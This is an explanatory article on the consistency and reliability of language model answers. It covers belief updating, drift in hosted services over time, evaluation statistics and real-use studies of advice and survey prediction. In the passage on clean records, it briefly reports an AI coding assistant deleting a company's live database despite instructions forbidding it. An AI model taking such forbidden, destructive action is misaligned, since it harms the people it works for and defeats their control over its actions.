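Pal and colleagues also tested cases where an update was justified, using patient records from a diabetes dataset. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements and obtained its probability that the patient had diabetes. In a second message, they revealed the rest and asked again. The second message added real evidence, so the probability should have changed.

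To work out how far it should have moved, they also obtained the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes. Bayes' rule combines these with the first probability. Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and judges the new measurements to have a probability of 0.60 if the patient has diabetes and 0.20 otherwise. Its new probability should be

(0.60 × 0.30) ÷ (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.56.

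If the model says 0.90 instead, it has overreacted by its own standards.

The average squared gap between the models' new probabilities and the calculated ones ranged from 0.06 for Llama to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from poor estimates of the measurements' likelihood, which a person would also find hard to judge.

A simpler comparison that avoids that problem is how well each probability predicted the actual diagnosis. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability did worse than the first, even though the model had more relevant information by then. The researchers read these probabilities from a forced single-letter reply, and a model that could reason at length might do better. Still, this result is more worrying than a model changing its answer after "Are you sure?", because here the models had a good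 reason to change their estimates but did so badly.

### Beliefs without an answer key

A model may contradict itself just because it can't follow a problem, so its skill at a task can affect its consistency score. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this by writing multiple-choice questions in which any option the model chooses is correct. They then compare the model's belief before and after the context grows.

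For example, a puzzle might leave open whether Anna or Ben owns a dog, so a model could choose either. If it chooses Anna and the text continues from there, its later answers should be consistent with that choice. To check this, the researcher only needs to know what the model chose, and can look separately for faulty reasoning or a general preference for certain options.

Tsujimura and colleagues found that greater model size alone did not improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematical text did. The models with this training also made more logical errors, so a test that did not separate inconsistency from logical errors could have missed the improvement or mistaken it for a decline.

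*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game that also needs no fixed answer. One player secretly chooses a number and answers questions about it. Another model checks the answers for contradictions, such as one answer that implies a number below 5 and a later one that implies a number above 5. If the player never writes its number down, each answer can sound reasonable even though no single number fits them all. The checking model is instructed to treat ambiguous answers as potential inconsistencies, so it may report more contradictions than there are.

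Leaving accuracy out of the measure allows a fairer comparison between weak and strong models and avoids the risk of a faulty answer key. But when every option is acceptable, changing an answer can never correct an error. A model that keeps its choice in such a test has shown that it can stick to a commitment, though it might stick just as firmly to a false answer about the climate, or abandon a true one when a user objects.

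## The same service questioned weeks or months apart

There is good evidence that a service's answers to the same questions change over weeks or months, sometimes even when the version name stays the same. Researchers can seldom say why, and the best-known early result mostly measured a change in one model's default answer.

### Is 17077 a prime number?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI let developers request either version of each model by name. The study used the same prompts for both versions, at a temperature of 0.1.

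The study's most famous test was to ask models whether a number is prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly in March and only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime". They concluded that the models' behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the original study showed a loss of ability.

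Chen and colleagues revised the test to include 500 composite numbers. The last three rows of this table are calculations for simple rules, not results from either study:

| | Primes only | Primes and composites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 51.1% |
| Always answering "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answering "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| Answering "composite" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | about 84% |

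The revision supports the criticism. In June, GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so its score of 51.1% is a poor measure of its ability to tell whether a number is prime.

The last row of the table suggests that even the March score of 84% may not reflect much real ability. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Anyone who looked only at the last digit would have matched GPT-4's score. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which may be why the same version did so badly on their test.

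The prompt also told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's replies averaged 638 characters in March and about 4 in June, so the June version was ignoring this instruction. A second test, which asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a given range, supports this explanation (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1). Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. The June version was therefore no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out the steps that had made the March version accurate.

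Whether this counts as a decline depends on the user. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, the service is worse for someone whose prompt worked in March and failed in June, even if another prompt would restore the old accuracy.

The scoring method can reverse the direction of a measured change. On programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the June version scored 70%.

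As in the repeated tests of small models, many answers changed even though average accuracy stayed nearly the same. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between versions, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

### How much disagreement is normal?

Some of those exam answers would have changed even if the questions had been repeated the same day. To attribute a change to the passage of time, a researcher needs to send exactly the same prompts on both dates, record which version answered, and measure how much that version's answers vary when the prompts are repeated immediately. Cicek and colleagues used a different model in each year's round of business hypotheses, so their results can't show that the passage of time caused a change.

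For one task, Chen and colleagues measured how often the same version's answers changed between runs. They put 1,506 questions from US opinion polls to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, and 27% of the answers differed between versions. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Even the higher figure could account for only about a quarter of the 27%, so most of the change was a real difference between versions. They report no such figures for the medical exam, where random variation may well have been larger because the model reasoned at length before answering.

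*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the 2.8% and 7.0% figures as the closest published counterpart to a "null test", which compares two samples from an unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The idea comes from sciences where people check a scale against itself and against known weights before trusting it.

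The "disposition" in the title means a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it turns down resources it doesn't need. Kaplan tested this tendency with 30 questions, each worded six ways, and had another model sort the replies into acceptable and unacceptable. Drift is the change in the share of acceptable replies. In null tests on 40 model set-ups, two samples from the same set-up typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a monthly check of this size could show a 3-point "drift" in a model that had not changed.

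The smallest drift that a test can reliably detect follows from its standard error, which is the typical size of its random error:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a drift of this size. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. In one comparison, the smallest drift detectable with Kaplan's 30 questions was 3.2 points, so detecting 1.6 points would take about 120. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest drift detectable with the same questions was roughly 6.5 to 11 points.

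A report of "no change" needs a similar figure. Kaplan gives the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the interval runs from −4 to +1 points, for example, the service could still have drifted by up to 4 points. Without such a figure, a small study that found no change can look like evidence of stability.

To check that the instrument could detect real changes, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's share of acceptable answers fell by 30 points if it answered directly. If it reasoned first, the share fell by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from noise. So a finding of no drift applies only to the reasoning setting tested.

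Kaplan caused all of this drift deliberately, in two small models, and did not monitor a commercial service. Kaplan also found, incidentally, that the untrained model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers, even though its weights were the same. Two samples from one server would miss this variation, so a same-day repeat may understate how much an unchanged service varies over weeks.

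### One version of GPT-4.1, a year apart

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) questioned the pinned April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 14 September 2025 and again on 14 September 2026, using byte-identical sets of prompts. Every prompt contained the same start-up pitch and asked whether to invest and how many euros, but the founder's name and university varied between prompts. The model answered 5,400 times on each date, as part of a study of 248,400 calls to models from five companies.

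GPT-4.1 chose to invest every time on both dates. Its yes-or-no decisions were therefore perfectly consistent over a year, but the amounts it invested followed a different pattern. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two average amounts divided by the standard deviation. The last column comes from a further repeat five weeks later.

| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
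|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The preference for graduates of elite universities remained at about four fifths of its original size, and the smaller preference for women also remained. The advantage for French names disappeared, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so changes this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times if nothing had changed.

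Facchini is cautious about the individual effects because none of the changes was significant after correction when the tests treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent units. Testing by name is right for claims about French names in general, since the study used only six of them. But drift concerns only whether the model's answers to these particular prompts changed. Tests on the calls are more relevant to that, and by those tests the loss of the French advantage is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

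In the October repeat, GPT-4.1's elite preference had moved by 0.01 in five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the year. This is reassuring, but it is a single repeat. Other models were less steady over the same five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's elite preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol's had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of one run, so its fall may be ordinary instability.

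In 2025, Facchini's software did not save the model name that OpenAI's server returned with each answer, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is the code that requested it. Even with a complete record, an outside researcher could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the way it runs the model or had replaced it with another without announcing it.

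The other three models in the 2025 audit could not be questioned again in the same way because Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired its model, and the hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. Their successors also favoured elite graduates, but not always in the same form. The older DeepSeek model mostly gave elite founders more money, whereas its successor mostly funded them more often, and the gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

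### Half a bias gone in seven weeks

Such a change can happen in less than a year. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to moral dilemmas in June and August 2026. The model name stayed the same, and Anthropic's documentation describes the model as a snapshot with fixed weights.

Huang tracked two kinds of bias on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means no bias. The first is the effect of the order in which the prompt lists "yes" and "no". It shrank by nearly half, from −0.176 to −0.091. The second is a tendency to favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Huang measured it by comparing answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", since a consistent model should answer yes to one and no to the other. This bias was −0.273 both times.

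If Huang had reported only the second measure, the model would have looked perfectly stable. The exact match to three decimal places is probably partly luck, since random variation alone would usually change the last digit. The halving is also imprecise because it is based on 11 matched groups of prompts, but two larger comparisons showed falls of 41% to 48%, which makes a real change more likely.

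Other behaviour changed over the same period. When asked for a low level of reasoning, the model wrote 279 characters of reasoning in June and none in August. It also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. Both bias measures came from runs with reasoning switched off, so the loss of reasoning cannot directly explain the change in the first measure. But the loss does show how a company can alter a model's answers without changing its weights, especially given how much reasoning affected Kaplan's results.

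Anthropic's documentation says that the software around the model can change, including the parts that route requests, screen them for safety and sample the answers, and that this may produce "minor differences". Huang could not identify which part was responsible.

For other models, Huang sent identical prompts again after a few days or weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time after four. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer 85.7% of the time after about two weeks, and 82.5% of the time in a small set of 126 answers repeated after about three days. Since agreement was no higher after the shorter gap, Luna's disagreement seems to come mostly from random sampling rather than the passage of time. Its average position on the dilemmas also hardly moved.

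### Thirty days of political judgments

Daily measurements can show whether a change is gradual or sudden, which measurements on only two dates cannot. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral every day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using the ordinary chat interfaces. Each configuration was asked to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, and of 15 imaginary reforms on a scale from 1 to 5. Every prompt ran twice a day, in new chats.

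When a chatbot scored presidential actions twice on the same day, its two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot. Between consecutive days, the average difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger. This increase could come from daily drift, from a change in the prompt, or from both. The prompt listed all 40 actions together, in an order that changed every day but stayed the same for both of a day's runs.

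Vasilyev thinks the new order most likely caused the jump. One more day of news should hardly affect a judgment about something a president did years ago, yet the jump appeared for every chatbot. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's. The change of order may therefore have mattered about as much as those 24 days.

Vasilyev acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. A third daily run with the items in a new order would have helped. The same-day repeats also immediately followed the first runs, so they would have missed any variation within the day, such as between a quiet morning and a busy evening.

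On top of this slow drift, Vasilyev found three more abrupt changes:

- Mistral's average confidence in its scores for presidential actions, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.05 to 2.92 when the company moved the account to a new version of its chat service. The most visible sign was a renamed menu option.
- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026. On those days it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested.
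- On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores. At one of its two settings, the share of zeros was 8%, compared with 0.3% on the other days before 22 September. On that date Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Opus 5 went back to normal.

Neither the interface nor Opus 5's description of itself showed the third change. Vasilyev saw the data before picking out the five days, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. But 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly between all the days before the release and all the days after it.

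A short episode like this is a problem for any study that uses only two dates. Comparing Opus 5's answers on 15 September and 12 October would have shown a clear change, but starting a day earlier would have shown a much smaller one. Facchini collected each set of GPT-4.1 answers on a single day, so an unusual day in September 2025 could also explain the difference a year later. An unusual day in 2026 is less likely, because the September and October results were similar.

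### Why an answer might change

At least six explanations compete when the same question gets a new answer, and each calls for a different check.

| Explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|
| The company has new weights behind the name | Save the model name returned with every answer, and question the old and new versions on the same day if both are available |
| The company has new serving software | Run an open-weight model with fixed software alongside the service, to check the rest of the experiment |
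| A hidden instruction has changed | Use the developer interface, save the full request, and consult any system prompts the company publishes |
| The model found different pages on the web | Switch off search, or save the pages |
| The facts have changed | Ask about settled matters, and check the answer key again on each date |
| Sampling produced a different answer | Ask every question several times on each date |

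Companies sometimes disclose that they have changed the model behind a name. According to Facchini, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 8 October 2026 and said so in its documentation. Saving the model name returned with each answer can help detect such changes, but only if the company reports the name accurately and gives different versions different names.

Serving software ranges from safety filters to batching, which can change the order in which a model adds numbers. Hidden instructions are a little easier to investigate. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month of Vasilyev's study. This is evidence against a new published instruction as the cause of the neutral days, but an undocumented one could still have caused them. Researchers can also add instructions by accident. Huang compared June and August using a command-line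 program that added its own text to every request, which meant checking that this text was the same both times, apart from dates and version numbers.

The timing of a change can also suggest its cause. *ChatLog* (2023), an early project that tracked ChatGPT during that year, found that scores changed in steps. On a reading-comprehension test, for example, F1 fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. A step that affects many unrelated questions at once suggests that the company changed something. If only the answers about a recent event change, new facts or web pages are the more likely cause.

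If a fact changes between two rounds of questions, a model that repeats its earlier correct answer will be wrong. For example, if a country gets a new president between rounds, a model that can search the web should change its answer about who holds the office. If the new answer is scored against the old answer key, the model would seem to have become less consistent and less accurate.

The reason an answer changed matters most for claims about what a model believes. If the company replaced the weights between a "yes" in March and a "no" in June, the answers may come from two models that each answer consistently, in which case the service is inconsistent but neither model is. If the weights are the same and only a hidden instruction changed, the two answers are better evidence that one model's answer depends on its context.

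## From controlled repetition to reliability in use

None of the experiments so far measured how often people get wrong or contradictory answers when they use a model for their own purposes. Each one kept most conditions fixed, and each supports a narrower claim:

| Study | What is repeated | What stays fixed | Answer key | Strongest claim the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassner and colleagues | Scoring of a growing set of answers, over ten batches | Network and rules | Hand labels, extended by the rules | A solver and reminders can make one model's answers fit these rules and labels better |
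| Cicek and colleagues | 719 true-or-false questions, ten times in each of two years | The hypotheses | Results in journal articles | GPT-5 mini repeats most of its errors on these hypotheses |
| Atil and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions, ten times | Prompt, temperature of zero, seed | Benchmark keys | Hosted models can vary even with random sampling switched off |
| Xu and colleagues | Questions a model got right 30 times out of 30, now after misleading text | Question, model, temperature | Reference answers | Thirty matching answers don't guarantee that an answer will survive misleading text |
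| Kim and colleagues | One question, up to 100 times in a single list | Question and model | Benchmark keys | On these questions, Llama's probabilities shift over the first few answers |
| Facchini | 5,400 requests, sent again a year later | Prompts and requested model name | None | Some of a service's tendencies differed between two dates under one name |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Agent tasks, five times | Task and surrounding software | Benchmark keys, minus known faulty tasks | How repeatable each agent's success is on these tasks |

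Extending such a claim to ordinary use can go wrong in two ways. The result may not hold for other questions, users and conditions, which is a lack of external validity. Or the score may not measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. For example, a unanimity rate has poor construct validity as a measure of reliability because a program that always answers "true" gets 100%.

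Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52.

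### What a clean record rules out

Ten right answers out of ten sound reassuring, but a model that fails a quarter of the time would still produce them about once in 18 attempts. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For n independent repeats without a failure, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Repeats without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
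|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When n repeats produce no failures and n is above about 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level therefore takes about 3,000 repeats without a failure.

An agent that succeeded in all five of Rabanser and colleagues' runs of a task could therefore still fail at that task almost half the time. The model answered each of the 995 questions in Xu and colleagues' pilot correctly 30 times out of 30, which is stronger evidence but doesn't prove perfect accuracy. A question that the model gets wrong 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing this 30-answer filter. Such questions could account for a few points of the fall to 33.8% after misleading text, but far from all of it.

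The calculation assumes that the repeats are independent. A model using special routines written by Thinking Machines Lab gave 1,000 identical replies to one prompt, so the last 999 added no information. A long series of replies without errors can therefore be no more informative than a single reply.

Some industries aim for failure rates too low to demonstrate through testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this rate would take about 3 billion test hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In addition to testing, engineers in aviation and nuclear power model how a system could fail.

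A count of failures also gives the same weight to a misspelt name and a deleted database. Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety scores out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%.

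### More questions or more repeats?

The bounds above apply only to the question that was repeated. For average accuracy over a whole subject, the choice of questions matters too, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two sources of error. If a researcher asks n questions K times each, the variance of the average score is

(between-question variance + within-question variance ÷ K) ÷ n.

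Between-question variance reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another, while within-question variance reflects how much its answers to the same question vary. Extra repeats reduce only the within-question variance.

In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes the between-question variance 1/12 and the within-question variance 1/6. A researcher who can afford 1,000 answers would then get these results:

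| Design | Standard error of average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1.6 points |
| 100 questions, ten times each | 3.2 points |
| 10 questions, a hundred times each | 9.2 points |

Even with unlimited repeats, the 100 questions would leave a standard error of 2.9 points.

Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. BeliefBank's 12,525 statements concern only 85 animals and plants, so they are weaker evidence about other subjects than as many unrelated statements would be.

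Lowering the temperature doesn't help, although it makes scores look steadier. Suppose again that the chances of success are spread evenly, this time on true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above half, and always wrong if it was below. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

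The choice of questions matters even more when failures are rare, because rare failures tend to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, about a juggler, some of the balls are golf balls and a fraction of those are blue. About 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, came from versions in which that fraction was 2/7. In one of these versions, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Repeating a version with a different fraction 3,000 times would never have revealed this weakness. A majority vote would not have fixed it either, since the researchers counted a failure only when the majority of several answers was wrong.

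The researchers used this clustering to find failures more efficiently. Their method identifies the versions that often cause failures, samples them more often, and gives each less weight to compensate. For instance, if versions with 2/7 make up 5% of all versions but 50% of the test, each failure on them counts as a tenth of a failure. This reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of up to 156. On one problem, two models that were both over 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the method needs similar questions with known answers and some failures to learn from, so the researchers left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures.

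Repeated answers are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the between-question variance cancels out, and what remains is often mostly variation between answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and separate error estimates, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Repeats are also the right choice when only a fixed list of questions matters, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public.

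Most claims about reliability cover more than a fixed list of questions, so the test questions should be a fair sample of the ones people will ask. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew any of their questions at random from a defined range. Many borrow questions from exams, which have their own quirks. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger ones. A company testing its own assistant can do better by drawing a random sample of the questions its customers have sent.

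### When the client's answer changes

In ordinary use, much of the variation comes from people. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this for financial advice. A US survey had asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 which of four answers described how much financial risk they were willing to take, and 41% chose a different answer the second time.

The researchers gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households and asked what share of its financial assets each household should put in stocks. Each household had two profiles, one with its 2007 risk answer and one with its 2009 answer. Both profiles used the household's 2007 age, income and wealth. As a control, the researchers also sent the same prompt twice for 200 of the households.

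| Average change in the advised stock share | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Identical prompt sent twice | 0.6 to 4.2 points |
| 2007 answer replaced by 2009 answer, all households | 10.5 to 16.3 points |
| The same, only households whose answer changed | 24 to 35 points |

These models would have looked steady in a test that only repeated identical prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash varied least on identical prompts, by 0.6 points, but its answers moved as much as any model's when a household's answer changed. Setting the temperature to zero did not detectably change these swings, which averaged 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over.

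An adviser should of course respond to what a client says about risk, so a large swing is not automatically a fault. Bakshi and colleagues argue that the models respond too strongly because the answer is so unreliable. The correlation between a household's answers in the two years was 0.47, and the other facts in the profile already predicted 21% of the variation in answers. Under a standard model of measurement error, a one-level change in the answer should then move the estimate of the client's attitude by only

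(0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

of a level. By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far.

That multiple is much less certain than the swings. It assumes that when the prompt describes the answer as very reliable, a model adjusts its advice to that answer as it would to a known attitude. It also treats every change between 2007 and 2009 as noise, although the financial crisis in between must have changed some people's attitudes. If the answer's true reliability were 0.8, which is higher than Bakshi and colleagues have seen for any single question of this kind, the multiple would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5. The swings don't depend on the crisis, though. For 171 people who rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart with no crisis in between, the advice moved by 11 to 18 points.

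### Real questions about security

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, took 270 requests for advice about digital security and privacy from an archive of real conversations with chatbots. They sent each request ten times to five models at their default settings. Three of the five, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored all the replies from 1 to 10 against a checklist and picked out the sentences relevant to each item. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each gave their own replies the highest average score, so the researchers averaged the three models' scores to reduce this bias. A separate program estimated how far the sentences from one run implied those from another. A request counted as consistently answered if this estimate averaged more than 0.5 over the 45 pairs of runs.

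| Model | Requests answered consistently | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

The threshold for consistency is low. If matching pairs of replies scored 1 and conflicting pairs 0, ten replies split seven to three would average 0.53 and count as consistent, even though three users in ten would get the opposite advice to the other seven.

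Replies with high quality scores could also conflict. One question was whether HTTPS, the secure version of the web's transfer protocol, makes a site safe. Claude Opus 4.7 replied in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored at least 9, presumably because the checklist didn't cover this difference.

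Kim, Wu and colleagues stress that the model with the lowest quality was the most consistent. It was ahead of GPT-5.5, the model with the highest quality, by only one request out of 270, so their ranking on consistency means very little. The commercial models could search the web, and some of their replies may have differed because their searches returned different pages.

Although the requests came from real users, the models received each one without the surrounding conversation. This probably matters little for the content of the requests, since only 10 of the 171 the researchers checked depended on the earlier conversation. But testing requests this way leaves out everything after the first reply.

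A study of questions about bird flu, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026), reported even higher consistency. The researchers adapted 15 questions from public discussions on Reddit and asked each one 30 times. They turned every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Both models averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

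These scores are hard to interpret as agreement. The researchers rescaled them, so two replies with no measured similarity would score 0.5, not 0. Two replies about bird flu in breast milk would score well above 0.5 just for sharing a subject, even if they contradicted each other on whether the virus can spread this way. Kim, Wu and colleagues chose to test whether replies imply each other because that method can detect contradictions.

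GPT-5 also appeared more consistent when the researchers reworded a question than when they repeated it exactly. This is probably because the repeat score is based on comparing single replies, while the rewording score is based on comparing averages of 30 replies, and averaging cancels out much of the variation. Dalla Pria and colleagues did not check accuracy, but they see their work as groundwork for doing so later.

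### The same wrong picture of the public

Some researchers use models to predict how people would answer a survey. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, three models predicted the answers of 340 real respondents from six facts about each, such as age and party. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost the same predictions in all ten runs. It predicted that 34% of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. Rerunning the model alone would not have revealed this error.

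Predicting more individual answers correctly doesn't necessarily make the predicted split of answers more accurate. Suppose 100 people have identical profiles, and 60 of them agree with a statement. Predicting "agree" for everyone is right for 60 people but implies that all 100 agree. Predicting "agree" for a random 60 and "disagree" for the other 40 is right for about 52 people and matches the overall split exactly.

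The researchers found a real case of this kind, though it arose differently. They rewrote the prompt in the style of a formal survey record and measured agreement with the respondents' own answers, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large misses more heavily. On a question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, Claude's kappa rose by 0.046, but its predicted distribution moved 0.036 of a step further from the real one on the three-step answer scale. Its squared errors also rose slightly, so the higher kappa came from more spread-out predictions rather than better guesses about individuals.

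The effect is small, and 15 of the 17 clear changes in fit to the real distribution, across all three models and two questions, were improvements. Higher agreement can therefore accompany worse measurement, but in this study it usually did not.

### Fifty answers alone, one answer with a user

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether a model's accuracy under repeated questioning predicts how well people do with its help. They put 396 exam questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 50 times each. They then paid people to answer the same questions while chatting with one of the models.

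Fifty answers per question give a fairly precise estimate of the model's own accuracy on each question. Yet the correlation between that estimate and the accuracy of people using the model was only about 0.45. The correlation would have been at least 0.88 if the two had differed only by sampling error. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them.

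People made the results worse in some cases and better in others. Some left out part of the question or the list of options, which gave the model less information. Others noticed mistakes in the model's reasoning, and Llama made more of these mistakes.

The test format also mattered. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as in many benchmarks, their scores differed from the accuracy of people using the models by an average of 21 points. Letting the models reply freely reduced the difference to 10 points. Researchers can therefore make a test without users considerably more realistic with little extra effort, though a large gap remains.

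Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants also answered exam questions for a bonus of ten cents each. Someone with a worrying symptom or a tax problem might try harder, but might also describe the problem less clearly than an exam does.

### Why control the conditions at all?

In ordinary use, it is hard to tell why an answer changed. If Bakshi and colleagues had followed real clients of an AI adviser from one year to the next, the clients' ages, savings and wording would all have changed along with their risk answers, and the model probably would have too. Instead, they changed only one answer and also repeated identical prompts, so they could attribute the swing to that answer. Thinking Machines Lab likewise traced its model's varying replies to the order of addition by fixing that order.

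Controlled tests can also compare remedies. Bakshi and colleagues tried adding a line to the prompt warning that people's risk answers are unreliable. This reduced the swings in advice for most models, but it also raised the average stock share recommended to clients who refused all risk from 4% to 22%. In another test, a one-level change in the risk answer moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. The warning cut this to 17.8 points but weakened the response to genuine changes of mind by about half. When the model instead asked about the change and the client called it a mistake, the swing fell to 1.9 points. If the client confirmed the change, the model still responded fully. The clients' replies were scripted and perfectly clear, so this approach would probably work less well in real conversations.

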